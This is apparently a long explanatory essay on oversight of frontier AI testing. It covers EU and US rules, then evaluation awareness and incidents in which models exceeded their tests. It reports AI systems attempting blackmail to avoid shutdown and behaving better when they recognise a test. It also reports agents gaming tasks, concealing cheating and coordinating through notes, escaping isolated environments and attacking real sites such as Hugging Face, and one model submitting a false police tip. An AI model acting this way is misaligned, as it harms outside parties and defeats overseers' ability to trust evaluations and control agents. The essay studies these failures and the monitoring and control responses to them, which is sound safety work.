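The Decoder's *Trump’s new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that OpenAI has called for CAISI testing of the most powerful models before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a testing requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. It also questions whether the country needs a new industry of private assessors, because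 there are only about five frontier developers and government testing could be faster and more independent.

That seems right for the most capable models. If five developers each released six models a year and every test took 30 days, CAISI would have two or three models in testing at any time. A well-funded institute could manage that but could not also test every bank's chatbot, so private assessors would still be needed.

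### What the European Commission can demand

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them adversarially, document the tests, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. A model has systemic risk if it is capable enough to cause harm on a large scale, which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

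However, the Act lets a developer use its own staff instead of outsiders, since the documentation must describe any "internal and/or external adversarial testing" (quoted in Longpre et al.).

Companies can sign the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators assess systemic risks, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company looked for evaluators early and found none. A company that found none must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The rule for banks is stricter, because a bank that cannot find qualified testers must hire less qualified ones and take precautions.

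The code also contains a safe harbour. Signatories give selected outside evaluators free access to models already on the market, and may not retaliate against them for testing or publishing that follows certain rules. A company can delay publication for at most 30 business days after learning of a finding, or longer in exceptional circumstances, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. This puts much of what Longpre and colleagues wanted into practice and makes some allowance for findings about weapons. But evaluators must apply to the company for access, so the code would not protect someone who tests without applying, such as the student with the receipt. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025.

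Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. If an evaluation raises serious and well-founded concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn or recalled. A company that does not comply can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

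The Commission can therefore compel a repair, which AISI cannot do. Unlike the ECB, though, it has no test manager who follows every test from the first plan to the last repair. It mostly learns about a model from the developer's documents and reports, then decides whether to look more closely.

### Three American bills

None of the three main US proposals had become law by early December 2026. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in who would do the testing and what the government could require:

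| Bill | Who tests | What the government could demand |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval before any advanced model is released |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Tests before internal or public use, compliance with government standards, limits on how fast capabilities grow, and human oversight |

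*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, announced the bill in July with sponsors from both parties. That version would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*. The bill has since changed, and Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally joined the revised version.

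The bill grew out of a longer draft, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with laws in California and New York. Unlike the state laws, the draft did not require actual harm, such as a death or an injury, for an event to count as a critical safety incident. Red teams try to find flaws before anyone gets hurt, so a rule that required harm would leave most of their findings unreported.

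Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would amount to a licensing system. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does despite the wording of the June order. Schiff (2026) had praised placing truly independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. Much would depend on who chose and paid the verification organisations. Before the 2008 crisis, the banks that sold mortgage securities chose the agencies that rated those securities, and an agency that gave low ratings could lose their business.

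The SAFE AI Act avoids that problem by using government evaluators. It would also cover models that a company uses only internally, which a licence for public release would miss. Evaluators who work inside a company see more, but they may gradually adopt its assumptions, as a bank's own testers may. The government could reduce that risk by moving its evaluators between companies.

According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the act would also require companies to report incidents and would impose civil penalties for violations. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues object that most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, the government could stop a dangerous model but would lack most of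 the routine testing that might reveal the danger.

AI companies are also lobbying over these rules. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect third parties. OpenAI's own proposal includes liability for severe harm. The Institute for Security and Technology considers this the part that would give the proposal's other duties consequences, but also the hardest part to define. A developer that ignored its red team's warning would have reason to fear a lawsuit, because a victim's lawyers could use the red team's report as evidence. For the same reason, a cautious company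 might order fewer tests or ask its testers to put less in writing. Regulators dealt with a similar temptation among banks by making the tests compulsory, not grading them pass or fail, and requiring a written plan for every finding.

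## When the system can recognise the test or act outside it

Bank tests are blind, meaning the defenders do not know about them. A test result is useful only if the defenders behave as they would on an ordinary day, and secrecy is the simplest way to make that likely. If Lindholt's analysts had known about their test, one of them would probably have been watching the payments system directly, and the bank would not have discovered that its alarm went to a dead mailbox. The airport red team saw how much difference advance warning can make when it told airports about its tests beforehand.

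An AI developer can keep a test secret from the staff who watch for misuse, as a bank would. Keeping the test secret from the model is harder, because the model has to read it. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested "evaluation awareness".

### Engines that detected the test

The best-known case in ordinary software involves Volkswagen's diesel cars. Regulators measured a car's exhaust in a laboratory, where it ran on rollers and followed a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's engine software checked signals such as the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the position of the steering wheel, which nobody turns during a test on rollers. The software ran the pollution controls in full when the signals matched a test and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as US rules allowed. Researchers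 at West Virginia University found the difference by measuring emissions from cars as they drove on ordinary roads. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, and about 11 million cars were found to contain the software.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote code to detect emissions tests, which meant that investigators could find the code and prosecutors could charge people. A language model may learn to detect tests during training without anyone planning it. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of staged situations in which it could cheat, and rewards it for behaving well. If the situations share telltale features, such as invented company names and conveniently placed passwords, the model may learn to behave well when those features are present, and nothing in the training guarantees that it will behave well when they are missing. Volkswagen's engineers knew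 that their cars polluted more on the road, but the developer may not know that the model behaves differently without those features.

### How well models recognise tests

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models how likely each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts was to be a test. The material came from 61 datasets and included both tests and real use. The score was the chance that a model would give a higher probability to a randomly chosen test than to a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Models and people both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on chats. Models were also much better than chance at identifying what a test was for.

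The researchers asked the models directly, so these scores don't show how often models notice a test unprompted. Some models have raised the subject themselves. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 told safety researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." In 2026 Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found evaluation awareness in 41.1 percent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quoted in November, reported still more signs of it.

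A figure like 41.1 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model suspects a test in real use. If it also did so in 41 percent of real conversations, it would be unable to tell tests from real use. Needham and colleagues avoided this problem by including real use, and developers could do the same by publishing both rates. The figure could also be too low, because testers often look for awareness in a model's written reasoning, and cues that the reasoning never mentions may still affect the answer.

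### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model's recognition of a test invalidates the result only if it changes the model's behaviour. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's email, which showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. In one version, they asked the model to consider whether the situation was real. It attempted blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. If it had taken half the runs for tests, the overall rate would have been about 31 percent, far below the rate when it believed the situation was real.

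This doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, since whatever led the model towards blackmail might also have made it more likely to call the situation real. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports causal evidence that awareness of a test makes models less likely to act covertly.

The effect is not always enough to prevent harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines cases in which Claude models attacked real systems during tests. Anthropic reports that when it edited one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was not a simulation, its model Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. This is only one transcript, but it suggests that a model can misbehave whether or not it thinks it is in a test.

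Evaluation awareness weakens the evidence from a good score without making it worthless. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. Because the newer model showed more signs of recognising tests, the same score is slightly weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and advises readers to consider the results alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. OpenAI expanded this caution a few days after publication.

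### Making tests harder to recognise

Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, with untidy inboxes, ordinary names and plenty of files unrelated to the temptation. This takes a lot of skilled work, and better models will probably notice subtler mistakes. Realism can also make a test more dangerous. An agent may recognise a simulation if no outside website responds, but giving it access to real websites means it could do real damage.

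Developers can also test models on real requests. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model on difficult requests drawn from its products. Lindholt could similarly take 3,000 of last month's conversations, remove the customers' names, and have a new version of its refund agent write the next reply in each. The conversations would contain few clues that this was a test. But if the new version asks for a receipt and the old one did not, the customer's next message no longer fits, and someone has to invent the rest of the conversation. The bank would also need to recreate its records as they stood at the time and make sure the agent did not pay the refund twice. Old conversations contain few of the rare situations that worry testers most, and no attacks that first appear later. Customers may also object to the bank using their messages in this way.

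Anthropic tried a different method on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It suppressed some of the model's internal activity associated with recognising tests, and the model then misbehaved more often in some tests. The method can reveal problems that ordinary tests miss, but only if researchers have found the right activity and can change it without affecting much else.

Researchers exposed Volkswagen by comparing its cars' emissions in the laboratory with their emissions on the road, and AI developers can make a similar comparison between tests and real use. If Lindholt's agent gives a wrong deadline in 1 of every 1,000 test conversations but 5 of every 1,000 real ones, the tests are misleading, whatever the reason. The method suits mistakes that are common enough to count and mild enough to tolerate. A bank would not want to use it for severe mistakes, such as emptying a customer's account, because it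 would have to wait for them to happen.

### Tests that reached real systems

Models can also make the opposite mistake and take the real world for a simulation. In the four incidents Anthropic examined, Claude was doing hacking exercises, and its instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. The same partner had built all four exercises, and in one of them Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

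Anthropic considers the models' actions misaligned but narrow in scope. The models kept trying to solve the exercises, did not hide what they had done, and sometimes tried to stop. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and identified three incidents. It missed some transcripts in which the models had internet access, and Anthropic did not find the fourth incident, from January 2026, until August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

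AISI had a similar problem in a test where it had deliberately provided internet access. It asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its hacking tests.

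Milder incidents occurred outside hacking exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes models running commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form and reaching restricted data. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. In most of them, Claude couldn't complete a task and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

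A case in July had a different cause. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a made-up tip. Its instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data and buying things, but did not mention forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later. The police learned of it only when the company told them, and then found it in their records marked as spam, Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour.

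In the most serious incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was measuring how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. They eventually reached the internet, searched for the answers on Hugging Face, and ran their own code on dozens of its servers. They also copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's accompanying technical report.

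| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged notes and reached the internet during training | One OpenAI team noticed some of this activity |
| 27 June | Triggered an alarm inside OpenAI's network | Staff traced it to the hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the internal server until it failed | OpenAI took the server offline, made repairs and resumed testing |
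| 8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI did not detect it |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect it |
| 16–17 July | Continued attacking OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face announced the break-in, and OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Triggered another alarm | OpenAI stopped the test and connected it to the break-in |

In this case, knowing about the test made the agents more dangerous. Most of them had already obtained the answers they needed by cheating. But they had read how the public version of the test worked, and wrongly concluded that OpenAI's version would also check how they had found the answers. Many therefore kept attacking Hugging Face, which did not improve their scores.

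The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October. It had found that the documents they voluntarily disclosed were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

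The companies may have a good legal defence, because the EU's AI Act exempts research and the incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A bank would find a similar argument harder to make, because EU rules govern the threat-led test itself and hold the bank responsible for any damage the test causes.

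### Which bank rules would have helped

OpenAI would probably have benefited most from a control team that received every serious alert and could stop the test. By 27 June its staff knew that a test was causing an attack inside the company's network. Another team had seen agents reach the internet a month earlier. The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand what the agents' notes meant. One team responsible for the whole test could have connected these events. OpenAI has since introduced clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

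A bank's reporting schedule would have been too slow, though. Bank testers report at least once a week, and the agents took only three days to get from the internet into Hugging Face. OpenAI was not running its automatic monitors, which read models' written reasoning, on this test. It believes they would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a faster system that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

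An outside test manager might have prevented Anthropic's four incidents by asking for proof that the exercises were offline. Someone could have checked this in a few minutes by trying to open an ordinary website from inside them.

Written rules of engagement are less reliable when the tester is a model. A human tester would know not to send the police an invented murder tip, even if the contract did not mention it. Haiku's instructions listed several forbidden actions, and the model did something not on the list. It would be safer to list the actions an agent is permitted to take and have ordinary software block the rest.

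Bank rules allow a bank to give its testers a laptop, but not to switch off a security control for them. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, however, all ran their hacking tests without the usual safeguards because they wanted to know the most a model could do. That is a good reason, but removing the safeguards leaves the isolated environment as the main protection for everyone outside. OpenAI later found that the standard instructions and software around ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test.

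A live test of a bank's systems also depends on the bank's consent. Hugging Face had not agreed to a test, so even a perfectly supervised attack on it would have been unacceptable.

### An insider without a motive

Security teams already simulate malicious insiders, and in some ways an AI agent resembles one. It starts behind the outer defences, with real passwords and a legitimate job. OpenAI's agents exchanged their first notes using access that the company had given them, without exploiting any vulnerability. To protect itself against dishonest employees, a bank limits what each can reach, requires a second person for important actions, and keeps records that the employee cannot alter. These measures would work for agents too.

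Tests have also produced behaviour that resembles the fraud banks investigate. The Jerusalem Post reports that in 2025 Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail and other insider-style misconduct in up to 96 percent of scenarios. In more recent Anthropic case studies, agents altered records and hid a change to code. OpenAI's agents also sometimes tried to conceal their cheating.

However, programmes for catching human insiders rely heavily on motive. They look for debts, grievances and sudden resignations, and depend on most employees fearing dismissal or prison. An agent shows none of these warning signs and has no career to lose. Anthropic believes the blackmail came from internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Anthropic says its newer models no longer show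 this behaviour. A developer may also run thousands of copies of one model, all with the same weakness, whereas a dishonest employee usually has few accomplices.

A better comparison might be an employee with an impossible target. Workers at the American bank Wells Fargo opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorised, largely because their sales targets were very hard to meet honestly. Most were presumably not trying to hurt the bank. OpenAI's agents faced a similar problem, since 93 percent of the tasks they discussed in their notes were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. A red team can test for this by giving an agent an impossible task and checking whether it stops.

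OpenAI has built a test along these lines. It reports that, without the safeguards used in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This would be a major improvement if it held in real use. But GPT-6 Astra often showed signs of recognising tests, and an impossible hacking task may be fairly easy to recognise as one. The company could check the result against ordinary work, where missing files and broken links occur naturally.
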